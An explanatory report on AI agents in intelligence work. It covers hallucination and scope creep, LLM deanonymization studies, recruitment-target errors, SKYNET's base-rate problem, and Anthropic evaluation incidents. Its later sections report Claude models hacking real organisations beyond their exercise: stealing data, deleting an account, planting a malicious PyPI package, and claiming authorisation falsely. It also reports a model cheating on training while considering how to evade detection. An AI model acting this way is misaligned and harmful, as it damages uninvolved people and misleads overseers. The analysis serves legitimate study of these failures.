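# AI Agents in Intelligence Work: Misidentified Targets, Fabricated Reporting and Scope Creep

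## How AI agents gather intelligence, and what counts as a hallucination

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal, planning and taking many steps with little supervision. It can research a person or company by searching the web and querying databases, then compare the results and write a report. If it has access to a computer network, it can also run commands there. Hackers already use agents against government systems, and the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) plans to build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software. In this report, the operator is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and is responsible for it, and the target is the person, organisation or computer system that an operation is directed at.

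An agent can fail its operator in four main ways. Misidentification means treating the wrong person, organisation or system as the target, or giving the right one the wrong status. Fabricated reporting means presenting invented or overstated findings or actions as fact. Scope creep means going beyond the authorised targets, methods, places or period while still pursuing the assigned goal. Exposure means revealing the operation, its operator or its sources to people who should not know of them. Intelligence services publish little, so most public evidence on these failures comes from police work, cyber operations and tests of models, and conclusions about espionage are inferred from that evidence.

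### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. To turn it into an agent, a developer connects it to ordinary software that supplies a goal and a list of tools, such as a search engine or a database. The model writes a plan and then a request to use one of the tools. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text so far, and the model reads all of it before writing the next step. This continues until the model writes a final answer or the software stops it.

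Artex is a hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released in July 2026. A user states a goal in plain language, and specialised agents turn it into commands with little further human input, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). Artex connects to outside models rather than using its own, most often Chinese models from DeepSeek.

An agent relies mostly on the running text. If the model writes at the third step that a man works for a shipping firm, with no record to support the claim, that sentence remains among the genuine search results at the tenth step, and the model may build on it as if a database had returned it. Longer runs give more chances for this to happen. If each step had a 1 per cent chance of adding an invented detail, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in *n* steps would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 40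 per cent over 50 steps and 63 per cent over 100. The 1 per cent figure is illustrative, not measured. Real steps depend on one another, and an agent sometimes corrects itself when a later result contradicts an earlier claim.

The model generates the final report the same way it generates any other text. The surrounding software can log which tools ran and what they returned, but nothing guarantees that the report will match that log.

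### From tasking to reporting

Intelligence work has four stages. Tasking is the instruction about what to find out or do. Collection is gathering the material, whether from public records, intercepted messages or people. Analysis is working out what the material means and how far to trust it, and reporting is delivering the result to whoever asked for it. In a large service, different people usually do these jobs, so at each handover somebody can ask where a claim came from. An AI agent can go from tasking to finished report in a single run, without any handovers.

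In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, the former CIA officer Mulligan (2026) points out that someone without tasking on a technical subject may come across valuable information and not recognise it. A badly worded instruction could cause an AI agent to miss information in the same way.

Espionage in the narrow sense collects secrets from human sources. A case officer spots a person with access to the wanted information, assesses whether that person is suitable and might cooperate, and develops a relationship with them. If the person agrees to work for the service, the officer has recruited a source and then handles them, which means keeping in contact, passing on tasking, receiving what they bring and protecting them. (Intelligence officers often call such a source an "agent"; here the word always means the AI kind.)

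*The Digital Case Officer*, published in 2025 by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US research group on technology and national security, illustrates how much of this work software could take over. It opens with a fictional day in 2028 on which a case officer works with a system called MARA. SCSP states that a language model wrote the story.

MARA searches public, commercial and classified data for people who might be open to recruitment and picks out a researcher, codenamed ALMOND, in another country's research and development ministry. It compiles a profile of ALMOND's suitability, access and motivation, scores it and proposes an approach. Once the officer authorises contact, MARA uses an invented persona for the first week of online conversation. The officer then takes over the relationship and meets ALMOND in person. Afterwards MARA drafts the contact report, which the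 officer revises and approves. MARA also suggests looking into one of ALMOND's colleagues. The officer allows it to profile the colleague but postpones any outreach.

MARA therefore does the spotting, most of the assessing, the start of the developing and the first draft of the reporting. The officer still makes the decisions, in line with SCSP's wider demand for human control over recruitment, but bases them on material that MARA selected and summarised. For example, part of the case for approaching ALMOND is a set of anonymous posts. SCSP does not explain how MARA established that ALMOND wrote them, although every later step depends on that attribution being correct.

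SCSP drew on workshops and unclassified sources, and it recommends what US services should build. Its claim that an AI system could manage hundreds of such conversations at once is a forecast and doesn't show that any service does this now.

### What is publicly known about actual use

The CIA's own statements concern analysis. On 9 April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, told an SCSP event that the agency would build AI coworkers into its analytic platforms. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) quotes him as saying that they would "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards", and puts this within the next couple of years. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It won't do the thinking for our analysts." He also expected officers to run teams of AI agents eventually.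 Government Executive's version of the article, published under the same title (2026), adds that humans would stay in the process.

Those were all plans, but Ellis also said the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report written with no human involvement. It also dates the use of AI at the CIA and at Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, to 2024 or earlier. But a model can write a report from material that people have already collected, so neither description shows that an agent decided what to look for.

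There is no public confirmation that AI agents choose and approach human sources, as MARA does in the story. Mulligan writes that AI is already changing how case officers work, but he describes his article as an argument about what intelligence services should do, with few claims about present operations.

There is more evidence of state-linked hacking, although the evidence about the tool, Artex, is firmer than the evidence about who uses it. In its November alert, the FBI traced malicious use of Artex back to August 2026 and reported that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Its varied users included criminals who stole personal data from South Korean financial institutions, so finding Artex in a network does not show that a government was behind the intrusion.

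On 24 November the Associated Press cited an unnamed person who said that attackers had entered a CIA system for open-source intelligence, which is drawn from publicly available data (Cooper, 2026, *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says*). The culprit was then unknown. On 4 December *The New York Times* reported that US officials now thought hackers tied to China were most likely responsible for several breaches of US agencies, and that the attackers had used Artex. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) names the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department as other probable victims. It was unclear how important the breaches were.

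A day later, the FBI issued an official statement, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which said that AI-enabled campaigns against government, law enforcement and other organisations had begun by October 2026. "Super intelligence" here means AI; a presidential order prescribes the term (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). The FBI named neither the agencies nor the attackers.

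The link to China is uncertain. Reuters, whose story The Jerusalem Post ran as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, could not verify the *Times* report. The newspaper's headline also called the systems classified, whereas the Associated Press's source had said that the CIA breach involved no classified information. Pavithran notes in *China-Linked Hackers Exploit AI to Breach US Government Agencies* that the FBI's November alert did not connect Artex to these breaches or to China, and that the Chinese embassy dismissed the accusation as "politically motivated disinformation". Microsoft has found China-aligned hackers using Artex elsewhere, which makes the officials' view more plausible but does not show that those hackers broke into the CIA's system.

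The FBI confirms that attackers are using agents against government bodies, but the claim that China was involved in these particular breaches is based on what officials told the *Times*. By contrast, in the GTG-1002 campaign of 2025, Anthropic could examine its own model's activity before it blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group.

### Three forms of hallucination

A hallucination is a statement or belief that a model produces and treats as true although nothing it was given or found supports it. With chatbots, people mostly use the word for false facts. An agent can be wrong about more things because it also acts and reports on its actions.

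In a hypothetical task, an intelligence service asks an agent to profile Lena Maric, who buys equipment for a shipbuilder called Norvik. The agent may use only public records and may not contact anyone.

The agent might make a false claim about the world, such as writing that Maric studied in Trieste when no record mentions her education. It might make a false claim about its own actions, such as writing that it checked the company register when it never opened it. It might also act on a false belief about its situation, such as that the task is a training exercise with made-up people, and so take less care over whom it contacts. "Belief" here means an assumption that steers what the agent does, and implies nothing about consciousness.

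Each form calls for different evidence. Testing the claim about Trieste requires evidence from outside the agent's own output. The log of tool calls shows whether the agent opened the register. A false belief about the situation is harder to catch, because the agent may never write it down. Graves describes an Anthropic method that translates part of a model's internal activity into readable text. In safety tests, this method suggested that two Claude models more often believed they were being tested than their written answers indicated. Those beliefs were correct, but an unstated belief could be wrong in a live operation.

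Not every false statement is a hallucination. If the agent reports that Maric left Norvik in March and she did not, the error could have several origins.

| Origin | What happened | What the records of the run contain |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model produced the departure with nothing behind it | No result that mentions a departure |
| Bad data | A directory carried a false entry and the agent repeated it | The false entry and its source |
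| Deliberate deception | The agent found that Maric still works there and knowingly wrote the opposite | A result that contradicts the report |
| Misuse by the operator | The operator told the agent to write it | The operator's instruction |

Mulligan warns that human sources can use language models to invent plausible intelligence and sell it to their case officers. An agent that summarised such material faithfully would pass on the fabrication without hallucinating, and the remedy would be to vet the source.

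Deception is the hardest of the four to establish. A log record that contradicts an agent's statement is equally consistent with the agent lying and with it overlooking the record. Distinguishing the two requires evidence of what information the model was using when it wrote the statement. Graves cites a case with evidence of this kind, in which Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task while its internal activity showed it considering how to avoid detection.

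An agent that is being misused may be doing exactly what its operator wants. Artex's developer said he meant it for authorised security testing within defined limits, but hackers used it to attack organisations that had not authorised any testing. These attacks are not evidence that the agents misunderstood their task.

Graves classes a hallucinated answer as an accuracy problem, separate from the problem of a trusted system that misuses its access. This distinction works well for a system that only answers questions, but it is harder to apply to an agent. An agent that wrongly assumes it has permission will act on that assumption, so its factual error results in an unauthorised act.

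### How one failure leads to another

The Norvik task can produce all four failures in one run. Public records cover two women called Lena Maric, the buyer and a nurse, and the agent misidentifies its target by adding the nurse's work history to the buyer's profile. The company register then fails to load, but the agent writes that the register confirms the profile, which is fabricated reporting. To fill a remaining gap, it emails one of the nurse's former colleagues, which is scope creep because the tasking ruled out contact. The email mentions Norvik, and the puzzled colleague forwards it to the company. The operation is now exposed, because Norvik's security staff know that somebody is collecting information on their buyer.

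Because of the first mistake, the email went to a colleague of the wrong person, and the invented confirmation removed a reason to stop. If the agent had reported that the register was unavailable, a supervisor might have asked what connected a nurse with a shipbuilder.

Any of the four can also happen alone. An agent could profile the right Maric accurately and still break the rule on contact. It could expose the operation while staying within its permission, if a website it may lawfully search notifies people when someone views their page.

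Only some of these steps involve a hallucination. The claim about the register does, because the agent never saw an entry. The mix-up of the two women is better described as a bad inference, because a shared name is evidence, though far too weak to show that they were the same person. Whether the email involved a hallucination depends on what the agent believed about the ban on contact. If it assumed without any basis that the ban had lapsed, it acted on a false belief about its situation. If it understood that the ban applied and wrote anyway, it broke a rule, and better fact-checking would not have prevented that.

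## Choosing the wrong person as a recruitment target

An AI agent that proposes someone as a possible human source can make three kinds of error, each of which can occur without the others. In an identity error, the agent merges the records of two people into one profile. In a status error, it identifies the person correctly but misses a fact that puts him off limits under the rules, for example that he is a journalist, a minor or a citizen of the service's own country. In a motive error, it misjudges the person's reasons to cooperate by reading disaffection, or loyalty to the wrong side, into innocent behaviour.

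A reporter who covers an insurgency can leave much the same trail as an insurgent courier, because she travels between the same border towns every few weeks, telephones commanders and often changes her SIM card. An AI agent could attach another woman's arrest record to her, overlook her press card, or conclude from her travels that she carries messages for the insurgents and might agree to inform on them. Checking her passport number would prevent only the mistake about the arrest record.

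No intelligence service publishes how often it chooses the wrong people to recruit. The evidence here comes from legal texts, one leaked surveillance programme and tests on public data, so any conclusions about recruitment are inferences.

### Merging two people's records

An agent looking for a naval engineer called Tomas Havel may instead find his son, who has the same name, grew up at the same address and sells yachts. Suppose that 40 men in the country have that name and that one resident in 100 lives in the engineer's home port. If names and towns were independent, the agent could expect only about 0.4 other men called Tomas Havel to live there, so the match would look fairly safe. But the name, address and connection with boats all agree because the two men are related, and an agent that treats them as separate pieces of evidence counts the family tie three times. A birth year would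 tell the men apart, but web pages often leave it out. If the agent merges the two, the service may approach the son about designs that only the father has seen.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with web search on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles. The agent was given a description of each user, with names, links and other direct identifiers removed. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to name 86. About one in ten of the names it gave was wrong, and each profile cost one to four dollars to process. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts in public are easier to find than people who are trying to hide.

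The researchers also ran the agent on interviews with 33 scientists, and it proposed names for 11 of them. In two of those cases, the transcript contradicted the public profile of the person the agent had named. There was no answer key, so the researchers had to judge the other nine matches themselves and could not fully verify them. An intelligence service would usually have no answer key either.

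*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested 15 model configurations on 822 synthetic interviews, each of which a model wrote from public facts about a real, known person. The five best configurations identified 47 to 48 per cent of the interviewees. Only 18 to 45 per cent of the names suggested by the six strongest configurations with web search were right, partly because a model could suggest several candidates for one interview. Of the names that a model marked as high or very high confidence, 89 to 97 per cent were right.

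Filtering by confidence would thus remove most of the wrong names, at least for those six. But an operator can't apply the same filter to another model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 97 per cent of the "very high" names were correct but only 44 per cent of the "high" ones. The filter may also fail if a model's tools change. When Wen and Li switched off web search for DeepSeek-V4 Flash, accuracy among the names it marked as most confident fell from 99 to 55 per cent, while the share of names it marked as confident rose. An agent that loses its connection to a database halfway through a task might behave the same way.

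When the correct person appeared in the search results and the model still made an error, it named a specific wrong individual 82 per cent of the time. Wen and Li point out that a defence which steers an agent away from the right person may shift the harm to an unrelated one. In a recruitment search, the agency would then open a file on that unrelated person.

The models often guessed a name before they searched. In 184 interviews, Kimi K3 searched for the correct name before it could have read it in any result, and when Wen and Li reran those interviews with search disabled, it still named the right person in 81 per cent of them. The web pages confirmed its guess. These identifications were all correct, so they don't show that guessing first causes mistakes. But a wrong guess would also bring back pages about the person guessed, and some of their details would fit the interview.

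The other habit is explaining away contradictions. Wen and Li replaced some true details in the interviews with plausible false ones, which cut average accuracy from 75 to 34 per cent on a sample of 143. Several reasoning models identified the contradictions, attributed them to transcript errors and kept their candidate. That was correct in this test because the planted details were false. With the two Havels, however, a birth year that doesn't fit is the best available sign that there are two men, and a model that dismisses it as a typing error will treat them as one person.

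### Who is off limits, and under which rule

A protected person here is someone whom law or policy bars an intelligence service from recruiting, or allows it to recruit only with special approval. The rules differ by country and have many exceptions that an AI agent could easily get wrong.

Since 1996, US law has barred intelligence agencies from using certain journalists as an "agent or asset", which here means a human source. The ban, in Section 3324 of govinfo's *Title 50* (the official text of US law on war and national defence), covers people whose contract or press credentials authorise them to represent a US news organisation, and people whom a foreign government officially recognises as representing one. The President or the head of US intelligence can waive the ban for an individual by finding in writing that an overriding national security interest requires the waiver, and the intelligence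 committees of both houses of Congress must be notified.

Whether the statute protects a journalist depends on the employer's nationality. It covers a Kenyan correspondent with a New York newspaper's press card, but not an American who reports for a Qatari broadcaster or an American freelancer with no contract or credentials. An AI agent that reads the rule as "no American journalists" will wrongly rule out the two Americans and wrongly treat the Kenyan as a permissible target.

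Another exception to the ban covers voluntary cooperation by anyone who knows that they are helping US intelligence. It would not apply to a reporter who unknowingly helps an intelligence service by passing information to software with an invented persona, such as the fictional MARA system in SCSP's story.

The CIA's own regulations go further than the statute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Restrictions on the Use of Journalists for Intelligence Purposes* (2024), they prohibit using accredited journalists, foreign or American, as well as clergy and Peace Corps workers, and they allow the use of congressional employees only with the approval of the member or committee chair they work for. At a Senate hearing in 1996, then-director John Deutch defended keeping an exception for extreme threats to the country. Journalists there replied that any exception throws suspicion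 on every reporter, aid worker and member of the clergy abroad. If they are right, mistakenly approaching one correspondent also endangers people the service never considered recruiting.

*Executive Order 12333*, in the Department of Defense's text, allows US agencies to collect, keep or share information about "United States persons", who include citizens, permanent residents, and certain companies and associations, only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. It also requires agencies to use the least intrusive feasible techniques inside the country and against US persons abroad. Its rules on the conduct of intelligence activities do not ban recruiting US persons, and they expressly allow agencies to gather information on people reasonably believed to be potential sources, to judge their suitability or credibility. An AI agent that fails to notice a target's US passport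 has therefore probably built the profile under the wrong procedures, but has not necessarily picked someone the agency may not recruit.

The definition of a US person covers citizens whether or not the agency concerned knows their status, but it covers a foreigner with permanent residence only if the agency *knows* about that residence. This creates an odd incentive, because an AI agent that never looks for a residence permit leaves its operator with more freedom than one that looks and finds it. That is a reason to make the search compulsory.

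In the United Kingdom, police forces and intelligence services must have regard to the Home Office's *Covert Human Intelligence Sources revised code of practice* (2022). The code applies to people who covertly use a relationship to obtain information, and to the steps an authority takes to induce or ask someone to do so. Children may act as sources only in exceptional circumstances and after an enhanced risk assessment. Their authorisations last four months rather than the usual twelve and must be reviewed at least monthly, and the authority must inform the Investigatory Powers Commissioner within seven working days. A child under 16 may never inform on a parent. Vulnerable adults, meaning those who may be unable to look after themselves or protect themselves from serious harm or exploitation, may also act as sources only in exceptional circumstances.

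The code does not forbid recruiting journalists, but it protects their confidential material and sources. Anyone applying to obtain such material or identify a source must state that aim, and the official who grants the application must be satisfied that safeguards for handling the material are in place. A more senior official must authorise any operation that could reveal confidential journalistic, medical or legal information. If the subject is a lawyer acting in a professional capacity, the authority must assume that the operation is likely to turn up privileged material.

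To decide whether someone is a journalist under the code, officials have to weigh how often the person does journalistic work, how rigorously, what kind of information they collect, how they publish it and whether anyone pays them. A press card does not settle the question. Someone who publishes carefully checked documents from a ministry every week, unpaid, on a personal website may well qualify. An agent that writes "not a journalist" because it found no entry in a register of accredited correspondents has treated a missing record as proof that the person isn't one.

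Age is a simpler fact but can be just as hard to establish. Suppose an AI agent notices someone on an engineering forum who is 17 but writes like a graduate, and who mentions a parent's work at a defence firm. Her posts show technical skill but give almost no clue to her age, on which the whole British procedure depends. Because she is over 16, the code would not absolutely bar her from informing on her parent, but the authority would have to consider carefully whether that was justified and record its reasons. The rules that apply can also change during an operation, because the code goes by the person's age on the day an official grants or renews the authorisation.

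"Protected person" has a separate meaning in the law of war. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 uses it, broadly, for people in the hands of a party to a conflict, or of an occupying power, whose nationality they do not hold. Article 31 forbids physical or moral coercion against them, in particular to obtain information. An ordinary shopkeeper in occupied territory is a protected person under the Convention, although no rule on journalists or children applies to him. A US correspondent in a peaceful capital is covered by a rule on journalists but not by the Convention. An agent reading a single database field marked "protected" cannot tell which meaning was intended, so a service would need to record the rule along with the label.

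### Reading a motive into ordinary behaviour

MARA's case for approaching ALMOND, the researcher in SCSP's story, rests on anonymous posts questioning the ethics of national research policy, travel data placing ALMOND near known liaison locations, and signs of social withdrawal and professional frustration.

Even if MARA has the right person, each of these signs has an everyday explanation. A loyal official may criticise a policy because she wants it to work. Conferences take place in capital cities, where foreign services also have their offices. People withdraw from social life after a bereavement or the birth of a child. The signs may also share a cause, which would make three of them together weaker evidence than they seem. A difficult new manager, for example, could explain the frustration, the withdrawal and some of the posts. Mulligan says many potential sources in AI work are conflicted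 about what they do, which he sees as an opening for case officers. But if doubt is common, expressing it does little to distinguish the few who would talk to a foreign service from the many who would only complain to their friends.

The disaffection could even be fake. Later in the story, when the officer has already met ALMOND in person, MARA detects a pattern in ALMOND's online presence that resembles manipulation by an adversary's AI.

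Models can infer some personal traits well. Lermen and colleagues cite AutoProfiler, a 2025 system of four cooperating agents, whose developers reported 85 to 92 per cent accuracy at extracting sensitive attributes from pseudonymous accounts. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) tested models, agents and people at compiling profiles of 30 consenting computer scientists, and had human reviewers go through each extracted fact. These were deliberately easy subjects, with long public trails of publications and affiliations. (One product, Google's Deep Research with Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused every request.)

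Such tests work because somebody can look up the answer, such as whether a person lives in Lyon. No database records whether a researcher would betray her ministry, and she may not know herself. A service learns something only about the people it approaches, so it never finds out how many of those it passed over would have agreed. Even a refusal is ambiguous, because a willing person may distrust the particular stranger who approaches them. An 85 per cent score on occupations is therefore very weak evidence of how well an agent judges somebody's motives.

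### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an agent's judgements were nevertheless quite good. A search of a large population can still produce mostly mistakes, and the reason is arithmetic.

Let *b* be the base rate, which is the share of true matches in the whole population searched. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of true matches that the agent flags, and *f* the false positive rate, the share of everybody else that it flags by mistake. Correct flags then make up *b* × *d* of the population, and wrong flags make up (1 − *b*) × *f*. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives Bayes' rule:

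share of flags that are correct = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

An agent might screen a million profiles that contain 100 true matches, with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. It would flag 90 true matches and 9,999 of the other 999,900 people. Of these 10,089 flags, 0.9 per cent would be correct. If 2 per cent of the people flagged by mistake were protected persons, the list would contain about 200 of them, more than twice the number of true matches.

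All these figures are illustrative, but the table shows which of them matter most. Each row changes one thing about the example.

| Change | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct | Protected people wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 200 |
| Detection rises to 100% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% | 200 |
| False positive rate falls to 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 20 |
| False positive rate falls to 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% | 2 |
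| Search covers only 10,000 people, including all 100 matches | 90 | 99 | 48% | 2 |

The list improves when the false positive rate falls to about the base rate, here one in 10,000, or when the population shrinks. Finding every match barely helps. For the same reason, "90 per cent accurate" is a nearly useless description of a system like this without the false positive rate and the size of the group searched.

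The 2 per cent is probably the least realistic number in the example, because mistakes fall on people who resemble the target rather than at random. Journalists, aid workers and clergy travel to the same places as couriers and know some of the same people. The true matches may also include protected persons. A correspondent with excellent access and a real grievance, for example, is a correct match on identity and motive but still a status error.

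Bayes' rule can also be written in terms of odds, which makes it easier to weigh a single clue. Before the agent flags anyone, the odds that a profile is a match are 1 to 9,999. The agent is 90 times as likely to flag a match as a non-match, so a flag raises the odds to about 1 to 111. Suppose that half of all researchers who would cooperate post ethical doubts, and that a quarter of the others do. Such posts would only double the original odds. Three independent signs of that strength would multiply them by eight, to roughly 1 to 1,250, but ALMOND's three signs are unlikely to be independent.

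One result appears to contradict this pessimism. In a separate experiment, Lermen and colleagues tried to link earlier and later Reddit comments by the same person. They adapted Bayes' rule to also allow for the system picking the wrong match when a correct one exists. They calculated that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, their method would find at least 9 per cent of the matches, and 90 per cent of its answers would be right.

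For that to be true, the method could name no more than about one in a million of the users who had no match. The experiment included only 5,000 such users, so the calculation must rest on a threshold so strict that none of them received a wrong name. That doesn't establish a rate of one in a million. If the real rate were 0.06 per cent, a test of this size would still show no errors about one time in 20. At that rate, only about 1.5 per cent of the answers would be right. Lermen and colleagues note that their estimates vary a lot when matches are very rare. Their result shows that language models can be extremely selective, but not whether they are selective enough to search a whole country.

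### SKYNET

The best-known attempt to score a population in this way predates today's language models. The US National Security Agency (NSA) used a programme called SKYNET to look for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistani telephone records. In May 2015 The Intercept published NSA slides about it from 2012, leaked by Edward Snowden. They describe software that learned from the phones of known couriers, then scored other phones by travel, calling patterns and habits such as frequent changes of SIM card. The NSA was looking for suspects rather than possible sources, but a recruitment search on the same scale would also flag many of the wrong people, even with a low false-positive rate.

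The slides give two false positive rates, both for a setting at which the software missed half of the couriers. One version wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of phones and another 0.008 per cent. Across the 55 million phones mentioned in press accounts of the slides, those rates come to 99,000 and 4,400 wrong flags. The number of real couriers is unknown. If there had been 1,000, each version would have found 500, and about 0.5 per cent of the first version's flags and 10 per cent of the second's would have been correct.

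Even these rates are unreliable, because the NSA had very few known couriers to learn from: seven, according to press accounts. Missing half of them means missing three or four, and one more or one fewer would change the rate by about 14 percentage points.

Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, the head of Al Jazeera's office in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden, was among the highest-scoring people. A slide shows his photograph and watch-list number, and lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and as an employee of Al Jazeera. Zaidan denied belonging to either group, and his job explains why his movements and contacts would look like a courier's.

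If his denial is true, this was a motive error. The NSA had the right man and knew his profession, so neither better record matching nor a search for press credentials would have helped. The rules protecting journalists also have gaps. The US statute on correspondents did not cover Zaidan because he was a Syrian working for a Qatari broadcaster, although the CIA's rule on accredited foreign journalists would have been relevant to any attempt to recruit him.

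People still disagree about what the slides show. The watch-list number suggests that some US agency had already listed Zaidan, in which case the al-Qaeda label did not come from the software, which may only have found that he travelled like a courier. In February 2016 the technology site Ars Technica suggested that SKYNET might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people, and quoted the statistician Patrick Ball, who thought the NSA had too few known couriers to train and test the software properly. Martin Robbins replied in The Guardian that the slides describe a way of generating leads and contain no evidence that a score by itself ever led to a drone strike.

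Ball's point about the statistics holds whichever side is right about the strikes, and Robbins is right that the slides do not connect the two. Zaidan sued the US government in 2017, alleging that it had put him on a kill list, and a federal judge dismissed his claims the next year as speculative. The slides do show that a working journalist came out near the top of a search for terrorists' couriers, and that the NSA chose him as an example for its own presentation.

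### What better models would fix

Better models should reduce identity errors most. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, a simple similarity search found 4.4 per cent of the true matches when set so that 99 per cent of its answers were right. Adding language models to compare the leading candidates raised this to 45.1 per cent. In Wen and Li's tests, letting GPT-5 Mini reason more raised the accuracy of the names it gave confidently from 44 to 69 per cent. A more careful model is also more likely to flag the conflict between Tomas Havel's two birth years.

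More capable agents should also be able to avoid many status errors, since they can read a press directory in Urdu or work out a birthday from a school website. An agent will do so only if its tasking includes checking status, and it needs the right rule to apply. The British test for who is a journalist will still require judgement, however well the agent reads.

Progress in judging motive is the hardest to achieve and to measure. A model that understood people better might well recognise ALMOND's posts as the grumbling of a loyal employee, but its operator would have trouble confirming this without cases whose answers are known. To show that a false positive rate is as low as one in 10,000, a tester needs to run the model on about 30,000 people who are known not to be matches and get no false positives.

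A larger population also makes matching less accurate because it contains more people who resemble one another. Lermen and colleagues report that the share of matches their method identified fell from 68 to 55 per cent as the pool of candidates grew from 1,000 to 89,000. The decline is gentle, and they expect useful results even among millions of candidates. But that expectation is an extrapolation, and it assumes that the person sought is in the pool.

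The remaining remedy is to search fewer people. Mulligan gives the example of a spy who leaves a message in a discarded paper cup. No surveillance system could investigate everyone who drops litter in a city, he argues, but a security service can investigate every piece of litter dropped by a suspected intelligence officer. That prior suspicion raises the base rate before any software is used. In the table above, cutting the population from a million to 10,000 helped as much as cutting the agent's false alarm rate by a factor of 100.

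However, the 1 per cent false positive rate in that row of the table is probably too low for the smaller group. Suppose a service narrows its search for couriers to 10,000 people who have been in contact with insurgent commanders. This removes the shopkeepers and schoolteachers who were easy to rule out and leaves relatives, doctors, mediators and reporters, whose phone use looks far more like a courier's. If the agent wrongly flags 20 per cent of those who aren't couriers, it produces 1,980 wrong flags alongside 90 correct ones, so only about 4 per cent of the people on its list are couriers. Reporters would then make up well over 2 per cent of the mistakes.

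## Mistaking a real organisation for the assigned target

An AI agent can misidentify an organisation as well as a person. The best-documented cases come from security exercises in which Claude models, made by the US company Anthropic, broke into real organisations' computer systems while trying to attack fictional organisations. No intelligence service took part. These cases are much easier to study than SKYNET because Anthropic had a record of each model's actions and written reasoning, and could rerun the model from a chosen moment with the record altered.

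Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a target machine and find secret information, the flag. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the environment, had noticed. The instructions also set no limits on where to look for the flag. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks, though they kept their ordinary safety training.

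On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In four of the six, the model attacked the same company in the same exercise, so Anthropic counted three incidents. By the time of the report, Anthropic had made contact with two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

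That search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August. They included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reported in September that this wider search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in total, and no others as severe.

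### What the four models did

Opus 4.7 had to find the name of one user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions against the intended target, it looked for anything else belonging to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name. It downloaded every user's email address, read private data, deleted an account, and stopped only when the site no longer responded. In its reasoning, it described the website and its 433 users as real.

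Mythos 5 tried to reach its fictional company by publishing a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry that most Python software comes from. It took PyPI for part of the simulation. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them. One firm's system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The journalist Hakan (2026) reports in *The recent Anthropic security incident* that a member of an online group that looks for traces of AI agents independently identified the package.

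An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost access to its target machine when the test environment automatically shut it down after 24 hours. While looking for the machine, the model reached the internet, tested whether it was real, and concluded that it was a sealed copy. The model assumed nearby machines were other contestants' targets and broke into one, which belonged to an unrelated company. Later it recognised a real company's name, said the company was outside the exercise, and stopped.

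In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software blocked the command, and seven later attempts also failed. Between these attempts, it gained control of an outside organisation's machine, changed its settings and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model reached its text limit.

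### What each model had reason to believe

The operator had wrongly told all four models that the exercise had no internet connection. If that were true, any machine a model could reach would have to belong to the exercise, so a model's first contact with a real system could be an honest mistake. The model's instructions supported the belief, so it wasn't a hallucination.

Opus 4.7 could no longer use this excuse once it recognised a real business, because the site's presence showed that the instructions were wrong. It kept its conclusion but found another reason for it. When Anthropic stopped the record at various points and asked what the system was, the model on average gave a 47 per cent probability that a real company had agreed to take part, 27 per cent that the organisers had built the site, and 25 per cent that it was attacking a company that had nothing to do with the exercise. Its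 only evidence of an agreement was the name and the working connection, so the belief was close to a hallucination.

Opus 4.7 answered yes three times out of four when asked whether it had authorisation. When then asked who had granted it, the model acknowledged every time that its actions were not permitted. In reruns of key moments, its own reasoning addressed ownership or permission only 1.5 per cent of the time.

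Anthropic also added information to the records of Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, then reran each from a point shortly before it did harm.

| Model | Information added | Reruns in which it acted against real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the site belonged to an established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
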